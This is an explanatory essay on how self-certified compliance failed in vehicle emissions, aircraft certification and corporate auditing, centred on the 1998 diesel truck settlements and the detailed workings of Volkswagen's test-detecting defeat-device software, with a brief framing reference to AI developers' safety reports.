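# How certified self-reporting failed at Volkswagen, Boeing and Enron, and what this predicts for AI developers' reports

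## What does it mean for a company to certify its own compliance?

In many industries, the main evidence that a product is lawful or that a set of accounts is honest comes from the company that sells the product or keeps the accounts. A carmaker measures its own cars' exhaust, for example, and an aircraft manufacturer works out whether its own controls are safe. A self-report is information that a company produces about its own product, conduct or finances for a regulator or the public. A certification is the signed statement that goes with it, in which someone vouches that the report is true or that the product meets a legal standard. Government agencies also speak of "certifying" a car or an aircraft, meaning that they approve it, usually on the basis of the company's certification.

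Three American regulatory systems based on this arrangement have failed in well-documented ways. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed the official emissions test but polluted far more on the road. Two of Boeing's newly approved 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. These cases are now relevant to AI because developers of the most capable models file and publish safety reports about their own products.

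### Why regulators accept self-reports

A company usually knows its product better than any inspector could. It has prototypes long before the first sale, owns the test equipment, and employs the people who wrote the software. An inspector starting from nothing would first have to ask those people how the product works.

Cost is another reason regulators let companies certify their own compliance. *EPA vehicle and engine compliance* (2021), a presentation from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), puts the workload of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at roughly 600 certificates for 36 makers of cars and light trucks, plus about 300 for motorcycles. Federal rules prescribe five driving tests for cars, so running each test once per certificate would take about 3,000 laboratory tests. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says publicly that it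 lacks the resources to do all the necessary work for a growing industry. Resources were also a concern in the oversight of company accounts. At a February 2002 hearing, printed as the House Committee on Financial Services' *The Enron Collapse* (2002), Representative John LaFalce recalled having called for an increase of some 300 percent in the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market.

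The usual objection to self-certification is that a company profits from a favourable report about itself. Lying is punishable under all three regimes, but they differ in who checks the company. For emissions, a government laboratory repeats some of the manufacturer's tests. In aviation, some of the manufacturer's own employees check its work on the government's behalf. For accounts, a private accounting firm paid by the company checks them.

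### Emissions: the certificate of conformity

A carmaker needs a certificate of conformity from the EPA before it can sell a new model in the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Motor vehicle and motor vehicle engine compliance testing and certification*, a certificate lasts at most a year. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) separately certifies vehicles for sale in California.

The manufacturer first sorts its vehicles into test groups that share an engine design and a set of emission controls. It then tests vehicles that represent each group. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), a report by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, describes the procedure. The car is placed on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that imitate the resistance of a road. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The basic schedule simulates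 city driving and takes 1,874 seconds, about half an hour. Four other schedules cover highway driving, aggressive driving, a hot day with the air conditioning running, and cold weather.

The schedules are public, including how quickly the car must speed up and slow down. This makes results comparable between laboratories, but it also lets engine designers know in advance exactly what the test will look like.

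Cars emit more as they age, so the maker must also account for ageing. According to EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)*, a filing with the White House budget office, makers test a vehicle, or its main emission parts, when nearly new and again after the equivalent of a full working life. The difference in emissions is the deterioration factor, which they add to the result for a low-mileage car. Suppose such a car emits 0.04 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides (NOx), the pollutants at issue in the diesel cases, and ageing adds 0.02. The maker must then compare 0.06 with the legal limit.

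Along with test results, the maker's application must disclose every auxiliary emission control device (AECD). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* count as an AECD any element of design, including software, that senses something such as temperature, speed or gear and uses it to change how the emission controls work. Modern engines need such devices. Many diesels feed some exhaust back into the cylinders to reduce NOx, and a program might cut that flow when the engine is close to overheating. The Code's *Information requirements* (2011) oblige the maker to list each AECD, state what it senses and controls, justify it, and explain why it is not a defeat device.

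A defeat device is an AECD that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The definition has four exceptions:

1. The official driving tests already include those conditions to a substantial degree.
2. The vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident.
3. The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
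4. The device serves only emergency vehicles, such as ambulances, and keeps them from losing power because of trouble in the emission controls.

The first exception allows less than it seems to, because if the test includes the conditions in which the controls weaken, the test result will include the extra pollution. The second is more open to dispute, since engineers can honestly disagree about how much protection an engine needs. The definition does not depend on intent. The EPA Office of Inspector General notes that a defeat device can result from a poor design decision or from a failure to understand how parts of the engine interact, which is why the EPA wants to see the whole list.

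When testing is complete, the maker requests the certificate. Its authorised representative signs the request, which must include a statement that the test group complies with all applicable regulations. Volkswagen's applications included such a statement. Only if the EPA asks must the maker provide further information, including detailed technical descriptions of each auxiliary emission control device (AECD) and the basis for every compliance statement. The maker then has 15 business days to answer.

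The EPA also decides whether to repeat any of the tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It picks some vehicles at random and others for signs of risk, such as new technology. The EPA says it retests 10% to 15% of the vehicles that makers test for certification. When the EPA does not retest a vehicle, the maker must repeat the test itself if the same configuration has failed a standard before or if the first result was high. Otherwise, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confirmatory certification testing*, the maker's original figures become the official data. Since 2004 makers have also had to test customers' cars at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles and report the results, and the EPA tests some privately owned cars too.

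Until 2015, the EPA's retests before certification followed the same published schedules as the makers' tests. These retests could expose a badly calibrated laboratory or an invented number, but not a car that behaved differently outside those schedules. To detect such a car, the agency depended on the maker's own list of auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs), even though the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2011) already allowed it to test any vehicle in conditions typical of normal driving.

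The penalties, too, apply to the paperwork as well as the car. The part of the Clean Air Act on vehicles provides for civil enforcement and specifies no criminal penalties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025). Prosecutors used a different part of the act against Volkswagen. The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the company says they must prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement or certification, or left out information, in a document the act requires, and that the falsehood or omission was material. Leaving a device off the list can therefore be a crime even if every number in the application is correct. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Submitting information to EPA under this part*, which governs engine testing, also allows the EPA to cancel an approval by voiding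 the certificate if the company intentionally submits false, incomplete or misleading information.

### Aircraft: the type certificate and the company's own inspectors

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. The FAA separately approves each aircraft that leaves the factory. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate, and the FAA then mainly reviews the changes and whatever they affect.

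The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply to an aircraft and how the company will show that it meets each one, whether by calculation, laboratory test, inspection or flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes one rule that requires cockpit alerts to get the pilots' attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. The manufacturer's engineers would assemble drawings and test results to show that a new alert does this. Someone acting for the FAA would then examine the material and decide whether the design meets the rule. That decision is a compliance finding, and a large aircraft needs a great many of them. The manufacturer itself must also certify to the FAA that it has complied with the applicable requirements.

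The person who makes the finding need not work for the government. The U.S. Code allows the FAA to delegate examination, testing, inspection and even issuing the certificate to a qualified private person, subject to its supervision. The agency may withdraw the delegation at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. The FAA had relied on designees, private people who act in its name, for decades before it reorganised the system in 2005 and created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says the change gave manufacturers more authority to do certification work for the agency.

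Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a company rather than a series of individuals. The company sets up an ODA unit, which follows a procedures manual approved by the FAA. Boeing calls its unit members authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, but when they make a compliance finding they act for the FAA and are supposed to represent its interests. During the 737 MAX programme, the unit's lead administrator was a Boeing vice president. Federal rules require the company to protect unit members from interference and conflicting duties, though investigators have disputed how well this works.

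The FAA keeps some findings for its own engineers and can take back others it has delegated. A dedicated branch, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, supervises the company's unit. The FAA therefore examines part of the design itself and, for the rest, mainly supervises the people who examine it. A manufacturer that lies in an application can lose the certificate and is also subject to the general federal law on false statements. Under a version of that law that Representative Richard Baker read aloud at the opening of the Enron hearing in 2002, a person who knowingly falsifies or conceals a material fact faces a fine, up to five years in prison, or both.

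### Company accounts before 2002

A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must file an annual report with the SEC on Form 10-K. The report describes the business and its risks and contains the financial statements, which show what the company owns and owes, what it earned, and how cash moved in and out. The company's own managers prepare the report and make the many estimates on which its figures depend, such as the value of a contract that will pay out over 20 years.

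Before 2002, the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the head of accounting and at least a majority of the directors signed the filing. Their signatures had legal weight, and a wilful falsehood in a filing was punishable by up to ten years in prison. But the chief executive did not personally certify on the form that they had reviewed the report and believed it was accurate. This made it easier for an executive accused of fraud to claim ignorance of what the accountants had done.

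The law instead required an independent accounting firm to examine the financial statements and sign an audit opinion, its judgement on whether they presented the company's position fairly under generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American rules. Auditors test samples of transactions rather than checking every one, confirm balances with banks and customers, and question managers about their estimates. This provides what the profession calls reasonable assurance. An auditor with serious objections could qualify the opinion or refuse to give one, which would alarm investors and lenders.

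A company chose and paid its own auditor, and its managers often had the main say in the choice. The same firm could also sell the company consulting services. The law already required auditors to be independent, meaning free of financial or personal ties that could sway their judgement. But the accounting profession largely wrote its own auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed one another's work. SEC staff read only some of the annual reports companies filed and did not audit the companies' books.

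Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after Enron's collapse. The act required chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and made a wilfully false certification punishable by up to 20 years in prison. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying auditors, barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

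### The three regimes compared

| Regime | Who produces the evidence | Who signs | What the government checks itself | What a false statement risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | The carmaker, through its own tests and its own list of AECDs | An authorised representative of the carmaker | 10% to 15% of the vehicles that makers test for certification, and some cars already on the road | Loss of the certificate, civil penalties, prosecution |
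| Aircraft design | The manufacturer's engineers | The manufacturer, for its statement of compliance; ODA unit members, for findings they make on the FAA's behalf | Findings that the FAA keeps for itself, and the work of the ODA unit | Loss of the certificate or of the delegated authority, prosecution |
| Company accounts before 2002 | The company's managers; an outside auditor tests samples | Senior officers and a majority of directors, for the filing; the audit firm, for its opinion | A selection of filings, which SEC staff read without auditing the books | Lawsuits by the SEC and by investors, prosecution with up to ten years in prison |

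## Why did the 1998 truck-engine settlements not prevent Volkswagen's fraud?

In October 1998, seven companies that made up most of the diesel truck-engine industry settled EPA charges that they had programmed their engines to meet emissions limits in the official test but exceed them on the highway. They paid what was then the largest civil penalty in the history of US environmental law. Eight years later, Volkswagen chose to use a defeat device, which did much the same thing, in diesel cars that needed the EPA's approval.

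### How the truck engines passed the test

In a diesel engine, the piston compresses air until it is so hot that fuel ignites on injection. If the engine injects the fuel early, most of it burns while the gas is still tightly compressed. Temperature and pressure then peak higher, and the engine gets more work out of each gallon. But nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into NOx much faster at high temperatures. Injecting the fuel later keeps the peak temperature down and produces less NOx, but the engine burns more fuel for the same work.

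With mechanical fuel pumps, engine makers largely had to settle on one compromise between fuel consumption and NOx emissions. From the late 1980s, they sold engines with computers that could change the injection timing from moment to moment.

The EPA's certification test gave them a reason to use this freedom. The agency tested truck engines on a laboratory stand, without the truck, because different companies often build the engine and the vehicle. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers To Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* (1998), the test lasted 20 minutes and imitated stop-and-go city driving. It covered speeds of only 35 to 40 miles per hour and left out the steady high speeds common on highways, according to *EPA Fines Engine Makers* in the trucking newspaper Transport Topics. The limit was 4 grams of NOx per brake horsepower-hour, a unit of work done by the engine. The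 EPA alleged that the engines met this limit at low speeds but emitted up to 10 grams at steady high speeds.

The EPA alleged that the engines changed their injection timing on the highway to save fuel (summarised in *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2002). During the test, it said, they kept the timing that produced less NOx, so the test did not reveal the change.

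The EPA says it discovered the practice in 1997, after one company's engine failed an emissions test and the company had to let the agency examine it. Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reported that officials tested the engine more rigorously than usual and found that it polluted far more than it should. Around the same time, the EPA began using "rovers", instruments that measure a truck's exhaust on the road. When it questioned other makers, it learned that the practice was common.

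### What the companies agreed to

The seven companies were Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Volvo and Mack's parent, Renault. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) reports that they held 95% of the American market for heavy diesel engines and had sold about 1.3 million engines that emitted up to three times the NOx limit on the highway. In 1998 alone, these engines emitted more than 1.3 million tons of excess NOx, or 6% of all NOx from cars, trucks and industry.

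The civil penalty was $83.4 million, or about $64 per engine. The companies also agreed to spend $109.5 million on research and other environmental projects, and the EPA expected them to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, repairs and new testing. That brings the total to over $1 billion, or roughly $800 per engine. But some of this money went towards engines the companies would have needed anyway to meet limits due in 2004.

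The agreements brought those limits forward by 15 months, so that new engines had to emit no more than 2.5 grams by October 2002. Until then, the companies could keep selling engines with the disputed software if they emitted no more than 6 grams at steady speeds. For large trucks already on the road, the makers had to reduce emissions when an engine came in for rebuilding, and the EPA did not order a recall. Carol Browner, then head of the EPA, said engines were typically rebuilt every three years. She argued that requiring fixes at rebuilding would work better than a recall, which truck owners could ignore.

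### Did the makers break the law?

The companies denied it, arguing that EPA rules did not clearly prohibit their timing strategies and that the agency had known about them for years. An official of the American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, said the EPA had known for seven to nine years. According to the Transport Topics editorial *Good News, Not So Good News*, the engine makers also insisted that they had warned the agency as early as 1994 that its test did not represent real driving and that they could pass it by adjusting their electronic controls.

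Margo Oge, who ran the EPA office responsible for vehicle pollution, replied that the agency had not known until 1997 what the makers were doing, and that none of them had ever disclosed the software, although they were required to.

The House Commerce Committee examined the dispute and in 2000 called the EPA "grossly negligent". According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Report Blasts EPA Over Truck Emissions* (2000), the committee found that the EPA had not fixed its test despite credible information that it was inadequate. The committee's Republican chairman reportedly wanted to embarrass the Clinton administration in an election year, which is a reason to discount the tone. The committee did not decide whether the engine makers had broken the law, and thought that neither side would have clearly won at trial.

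The two accounts can be reconciled, because the EPA could have known for years that its test missed highway driving without knowing which engines had software that exploited this. That knowledge would count against the agency, but it would not excuse a manufacturer that left the software out of its application.

No court decided the question, because the companies settled. They say they had little choice. Engines need new certificates every year, and in 1998 the makers had conditional ones. A vice president of Mack complained that the EPA "held a gun to our head" by threatening to withhold certificates for 1999. A Volvo vice president expected at least two years of litigation, with a new court dispute over each year's certificates.

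In 2002, Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked the court to postpone the October deadline. They pointed out that the EPA's estimate of the cost of meeting the new limit had risen from $300 to $800 per engine to $8,943. The court accepted the EPA's explanation that the earlier estimate assumed engines that already met the 4-gram limit, while the later one started from engines that emitted 6 grams and so included the cost of removing the defeat devices. The court refused the request on September 5, a date given in EPA's *Detroit Diesel Corporation Diesel Engine Settlement*, because a delay would have been unfair to competitors that had developed compliant engines in time. Cummins, for instance, had told the court that it would meet the deadline and that a postponement would put it at a severe disadvantage.

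The evidence in that ruling also shows how small the original penalty was. The EPA estimated that bringing a 6-gram engine down to 2.5 grams would cost $3,620 in extra fuel over the engine's life. It had expected no lasting fuel cost for an engine that started at 4 grams. On these estimates, the excess pollution saved a truck's owner thousands of dollars, while the civil penalty cost the maker about $64 per engine. The maker did not receive the fuel savings, but an engine that burns less fuel is easier to sell.

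### Was the precedent ignored?

It is tempting to call the 1998 case an ignored precedent. For trucks, that would be wrong. The settlements led to two additional requirements, which the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Demonstrates Effective Controls for Its On-Road Heavy-Duty Vehicle Compliance Program* (2019) describes:

- A laboratory test runs the engine steadily at various speeds and loads, as in highway driving.
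- "Not-to-exceed" limits cap emissions whenever the engine stays within a defined range of speeds and loads for at least 30 seconds, on any route.

Both requirements are meant to stop software from advancing the injection timing on the highway, according to DieselNet's *US EPA signs final 2004 HD engine emission rule*. Most of the companies that settled had to meet them from October 2002. The EPA then extended them to the other makers, and they were fully in force by 2007. Makers of diesel truck engines must now also attach portable instruments to customers' trucks and report the trucks' emissions in ordinary use. The not-to-exceed limits have exemptions, for example at some temperatures and altitudes, but an engine cannot pass simply by recognising a fixed schedule of speeds.

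The EPA treated cars differently from trucks, even though carmakers had faced similar cases. In 1995, General Motors settled for $45 million over defeat devices in about 470,000 Cadillacs, which emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on. In June 1998, Ford settled for $7.8 million over defeat devices in 60,000 vans, and Honda settled for $267 million after disabling a monitor that detects engine misfires. The EPA responded with a letter requiring manufacturers to disclose and justify every auxiliary emission control device (AECD). It had also increased the number of driving tests from one to five over the years, but all five followed published schedules. The EPA therefore relied on carmakers to report honestly under the letter, whereas the new truck rules gave it a way to catch makers that did not.

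The agency also had equipment that could have exposed Volkswagen. It had pioneered portable instruments for measuring exhaust on the road, but used them to check fuel economy figures and test heavy trucks, Fortune (2015) reported. Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's vehicle office when the scandal broke, said the agency tested trucks on the road "because that's where the emissions are". Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, quote him as saying that diesel cars produced far less than 1% of vehicle emissions of NOx and other pollutants. Oge, who had left the agency in 2012, told Keyser (2015), in *US regulator missed its best chance to catch VW cheating*, that it could have caught Volkswagen by testing diesel cars the same way. But she did not regret the focus on trucks, which polluted more and whose makers had a record of cheating.

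Oge's argument is reasonable if the aim was to cut as much pollution as possible with a limited budget. The government estimated that the excess NOx from truck engines in 1998 equalled the emissions of 65 million extra cars. But these priorities meant that a company selling few diesel cars could reasonably expect the EPA to test them only on the published schedules. Grundler later called the decision a "lesson learned", according to CCJ's *EPA could have caught Volkswagen early on*.

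Outside experts told the EPA Office of Inspector General that there had been no clear warning sign of fraud at Volkswagen. They cited a common assumption that the risk of reputational damage and heavy American penalties would deter companies from fraud. The 1998 penalty of $64 per engine was weak support for that assumption.

The EPA had also warned Volkswagen itself about defeat devices in 1972, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Volkswagen Emissions Defeat Devices Violate EPA Emissions Rules* (2015). In July 1973, the agency accused Volkswagen of installing temperature-sensing switches that turned off pollution controls in the cold. The Independent reports that Volkswagen admitted to selling 1973 models with the switches but settled for $120,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The case covered about 25,000 cars, so the company paid less than $5 per car.

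That case was more than 30 years old when Volkswagen chose its diesel software, and probably few of the engineers involved had heard of it. More recently, in June 2005, Volkswagen settled a complaint that it had failed to tell the EPA promptly about defective oxygen sensors in at least 329,000 cars, according to EPA's *2005 Volkswagen of America Settlement*.

Volkswagen may also have known about other manufacturers' cases and gone ahead anyway. Lawsuits by several states allege that Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi researched American law and earlier enforcement cases before installing their devices, according to F&I and Showroom, a car-dealer magazine. Fortune (2016) reported that New York's lawsuit traces the technology to Audi engineers who were developing a diesel for the European market in 1999. That was a year after the truck settlements, which did not apply in Europe.

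The 1998 case did eventually help expose Volkswagen's fraud. A team at West Virginia University pioneered portable emissions testing as part of the settlement. David Carder, an engineer on that team, later led the university group that found Volkswagen's excess emissions, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA*.

### Cummins in 2024

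Some of the companies that settled in 1998 faced new allegations about their certificates. The EPA's later *Consent Decree* with Caterpillar records a complaint that the company sold engines that did not match the designs in its certificate applications. In a larger case, Cummins agreed in January 2024 to pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act.

The case involved diesel engines in large Ram pickup trucks. According to the Department of Justice's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees*, nearly a million trucks from model years 2013 to 2023 had software features that Cummins had not disclosed, and in more than 630,000 of them the software included defeat devices. The government said that during some normal driving these devices weakened the system that removes NOx from the exhaust, but the trucks still passed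 the standard tests. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins to Spend $2 billion in 'Defeat Device' Settlement* (2024) reported that Cummins denied the allegations and said it had "seen no evidence that anyone acted in bad faith".

The truck rules introduced after 1998 may not have covered these vehicles fully, because the EPA supervises some large pickups under its programme for cars. In 2015, after the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA warned manufacturers that it would begin testing in realistic driving conditions outside the published schedules. Those tests uncovered the Cummins devices, with help from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which questioned the company and tested similar trucks. According to the government, trucks with defeat devices continued through model year 2019, so the warning did not stop them immediately.

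Cummins's penalty comes to about $2,660 for each of the 630,000 trucks with defeat devices, more than 40 times the $64 per engine that truck-engine makers paid in civil penalties under the 1998 settlements. Spread over all 960,000 trucks with undisclosed software, it is still about $1,745 each. Consumer prices roughly doubled between the 1998 settlements and the Cummins settlement, which explains only a small part of the increase. But neither Volkswagen in 2006 nor Cummins when it designed its 2013 engines could have known about this penalty. The closest precedent for a diesel defeat device was still the 1998 settlements.

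## How did Volkswagen's diesels pass tests that they failed on the road?

When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017, it accepted as true the Statement of Facts attached to its plea agreement with the Department of Justice, which describes how the company cheated. The statement identifies the managers involved only as Supervisors A to F, all below the parent company's management board. Prosecutors were still investigating individuals and left out some of what they knew, so the statement is a better guide to what the engineers did than to how high in the company people knew about it.

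In 2006, Volkswagen was developing a 2.0-litre diesel engine for US'07, a project to sell a new line of diesel cars in the United States, which the company considered an important strategic goal. But the United States had tightened its NOx limit, and carmakers had to comply fully by model year 2007. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) gives the American limit as 43.5 milligrams per kilometre and the European limit for comparable diesels as 180.

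A diesel could meet the American limit, but every method had a drawback. Feeding more exhaust back into the cylinders reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. New York's lawsuit against Volkswagen alleged that the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. A NOx trap, a catalyst that stores the pollutant, fills up within five minutes, and the engine must then burn extra fuel to clean it. A third method, spraying a urea solution into the exhaust, requires a tank that someone has to refill.

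The managers concluded that they could not design an engine that both met the limit and attracted enough buyers. Volkswagen could have delayed the launch or sold a less appealing car. Instead, its engineers, with help from a Berlin engineering firm that Volkswagen half owned, developed software with two modes. The car met the limit in test mode, but the software sharply reduced the emission controls in street mode.

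Volkswagen sold about 585,000 cars with such software in the United States, roughly 500,000 with the 2.0-litre engine and 85,000 with a 3.0-litre engine from its subsidiary Audi. The plea agreement puts NOx emissions on the road at up to 35 times the American limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives up to 40 times for the smaller engine and up to nine times for the larger one. Forty times the American limit is about 1.7 grams per kilometre, almost ten times the looser European limit.

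### How the software recognised a test

The most detailed public account of the software comes from outside the company. *How They Did It*, a 2017 study by Contag, Li and colleagues, analyzed the program in the engine's control computer, which the German supplier Bosch made. The study found a function that treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. It was called the "acoustic condition", a name that suggests a feature for making the engine quieter.

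Early versions left test mode after a set time or a set number of engine revolutions. From about May 2007, the software also compared how far the car had travelled with how long it had been moving. An official test schedule fixes the car's speed at every second, and therefore how far it has travelled at each point. The American city schedule covers about 11 miles in 31 minutes, so a driver who has gone 11 miles after ten minutes on a highway cannot be following it. The software stored upper and lower limits on distance for up to seven driving patterns, several of which closely matched official tests. Once the car was outside the limits for all of them, the software switched to street mode.

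This design erred on the side that was safer for Volkswagen. A car that wrongly stayed in test mode on the road ran cleaner than intended, while one that wrongly switched to street mode in the laboratory would fail the test.

Other parts of the engine program then used the result to choose their settings. In Bosch's documents from 2005, the acoustic condition affected two subsystems, both for fuel injection. By 2009 it affected ten, including those for exhaust recirculation and the particulate filter.

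Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that long periods in test mode were straining the exhaust system. They decided to have the car start in street mode and switch to test mode only when the software recognised a test. To help it recognise tests more reliably, they added a signal from the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in new cars and later in existing ones during maintenance. It told customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

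### The 3.0-litre engines

Audi's larger engine used a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, that reacts with NOx in a catalyst. A larger dose removes more NOx, but Audi's engineers programmed the car to inject less in ordinary driving than in the test. Muncrief and colleagues report that the EPA found a software timer that kept the engine in a cleaner mode for about as long as the city test lasts.

According to the plea agreement, the lower dose let Audi fit a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and let customers drive further between service visits. So without cheating, Audi would have had to give up both advantages.

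Better equipment did not end the cheating in the 2.0-litre cars either. The third generation of their engine, from model year 2015, had an improved urea system. Yet Volkswagen told regulators that all three generations had a second set of settings for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

### The engineers who objected

Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea for the software from Audi. In an email to colleagues on 17 May 2006, one of them described Audi's version as "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it was designed to defeat the test, and warned that in this form it could "absolutely not be used for US'07".

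Supervisor F, a manager in engine development, authorised engineers to use it anyway. That autumn, junior engineers took their objections to Supervisor B, who ran the department, and their own bosses supported them. At a meeting in November, they explained what the software did. Supervisor B decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

In 2007, technical problems caused more disagreements within the team responsible for meeting American limits. Supervisor C, who had taken over the department, held a heated meeting on 5 October and authorised Supervisor F's team to continue. By then Supervisor C knew that the cars could pass only with the software.

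In July 2012, engineers investigating the failed parts gave separate briefings to Supervisor A, who then ran the department, and Supervisor E, a manager in quality and product safety. They used a document to show how the software worked, and both managers told them to destroy the document. Some employees then objected to the steering-wheel signal and asked Supervisor A to decide. He approved the signal in April 2013.

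An indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* alleges that Jens Hadler presided over the 2007 dispute, and that Heinz-Jakob Neusser and Bernd Gottweis encouraged concealment in 2012.

The objections went to managers who were responsible for the engine or its quality and would have had to answer for a cancelled launch or a recall. The consequences of being honest also grew over time. In 2006, Volkswagen could have dropped the software and accepted a delay. By 2013, it had been selling the cars for several years, and an admission would have revealed that every earlier application was false.

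### Who signed, and who knew?

The engines came from Germany, but the Engineering and Environmental Office of Volkswagen's American subsidiary, in Auburn Hills, Michigan, prepared the applications and submitted them to the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

A Volkswagen representative signed a statement that accompanied the company's applications to the EPA. The representative declared that, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", the emission controls would not cause pollution that posed an unreasonable risk to public health, except as the standards permitted. The representative also declared that the company had tested the vehicles "in accordance with good engineering practice".

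A phrase like "information and belief" can protect someone who signs in good faith after colleagues have misled them. It gave the company much less protection, because the statement referred to the information of the whole Volkswagen Group, including what managers in Germany knew. The plea agreement says that these managers and others "certified, and/or caused to be certified" that the cars met American standards. The words "caused to be certified" cover a case in which the person signing did not know about the software.

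It is less clear how much the Michigan office knew. The American subsidiary tested the cars at a centre in California, but tests on the published schedules would have shown that they complied. Some people in the office may still have known, since prosecutors charged Oliver Schmidt, its general manager from 2012 to early 2015, as a member of the conspiracy. German managers also dealt with regulators directly. Supervisor F attended some of the meetings at which Volkswagen employees described the emission controls in detail but did not mention the software.

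### Why a laboratory retest could not reveal it

The test results in the applications could all have been accurate, because the cars met the limit in test mode. The applications were still false, because they omitted an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) and stated that the cars complied. The EPA's retests followed the same published schedules, so the software would have recognised those too. The EPA acknowledged to its Office of Inspector General that it had no controls that could detect such a device.

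The university team that exposed the cars measured their exhaust on the road, while Contag and colleagues examined the code. They collected engine software from Volkswagen's online portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars, and used Bosch's technical documents to interpret it. They wrote a program to search for the central step in the Volkswagen device, in which the software looks up two distance limits for the same moment and checks whether the distance the car has travelled lies between them.

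The program found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 software versions. In 247 of these, the researchers confirmed that the acoustic condition changed the exhaust recirculation settings. This is stronger evidence than the code's presence alone, since a carmaker can leave a function in the software without using it.

Their method has limits as a tool for regulators. It would miss a simple timer, and the study largely excluded devices that alter urea dosing, so it reveals little about Audi's larger engine. The researchers also started after Volkswagen had confessed, and could build on earlier work that had located the function. Without that help, an inspector in 2008 would have had to notice that a function apparently about engine noise was recognising emissions tests.

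The study and the plea agreement differ on who created the device. Bosch's name was on the documents for all the code the researchers examined, and carmakers adapted the software by entering their own numbers, such as the distance limits. The researchers concluded that Bosch had created the device and Volkswagen had enabled it. According to the plea agreement, employees of Volkswagen and the Berlin firm designed it. Both accounts may be right if Bosch supplied a general function and the other two companies set it up to recognise American tests.

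### Why European approval missed it too

Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had similar software, more than 8 million of them in Europe. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) explains that a national authority approves each new model, and that the approval is valid throughout the EU. Outside bodies called technical services carry out the approval tests, sometimes on the carmaker's premises.

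Test bodies' dependence on carmakers for business cannot be the main reason Europe missed the software, because the EPA's government laboratory could not have found it with the published test schedules either. But that dependence does give a test body a reason to be lenient. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, objects that carmakers could choose any of 28 national authorities and that technical services are paid for their work.

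A more important difference was what carmakers had to disclose. Muncrief and colleagues found that the American and European bans on defeat devices were almost identical, but only the American rules required carmakers to list and justify every AECD. European rules called for some information about exhaust recirculation, including how it worked in the cold, but did not specify how carmakers should claim an exception to the ban or how authorities should judge the claim.

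Volkswagen's representatives relied on this difference when they testified to a British parliamentary committee. They argued that European rules did not require the company to declare its software or prohibit a car from recognising a test. They also appeared to argue that exhaust recirculation was not part of the emission control system, so reducing it did not make the software a defeat device. That second argument is hard to accept, because recirculation was the main way these cars controlled NOx.

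High emissions on the road were also less suspicious in Europe because they were common. In 2011, the European Commission's research centre had reported a significant gap between laboratory and road results. When several governments retested diesel cars after the scandal, almost all recent models exceeded the limits on the road, some by more than ten times. Carmakers often said they had to reduce emission controls to protect the engine. Renault, for instance, limited exhaust recirculation below 17°C, although Muncrief and colleagues note that Paris is colder than that 83% of the time.

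National authorities did little to test such explanations. Transport & Environment's *See, hear, speak no evil* reports that officials from Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Luxembourg appeared before a European Parliament inquiry, and that none of their authorities had checked cars outside the narrow approval test. The inquiry concluded that approval authorities had not looked for defeat devices.

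Since May 2016, European carmakers have had to declare any strategy that changes how the emission controls work, and the EU has added an approval test on public roads. The road test is the more important change, because American law already required carmakers to declare such software and Volkswagen did not declare it.

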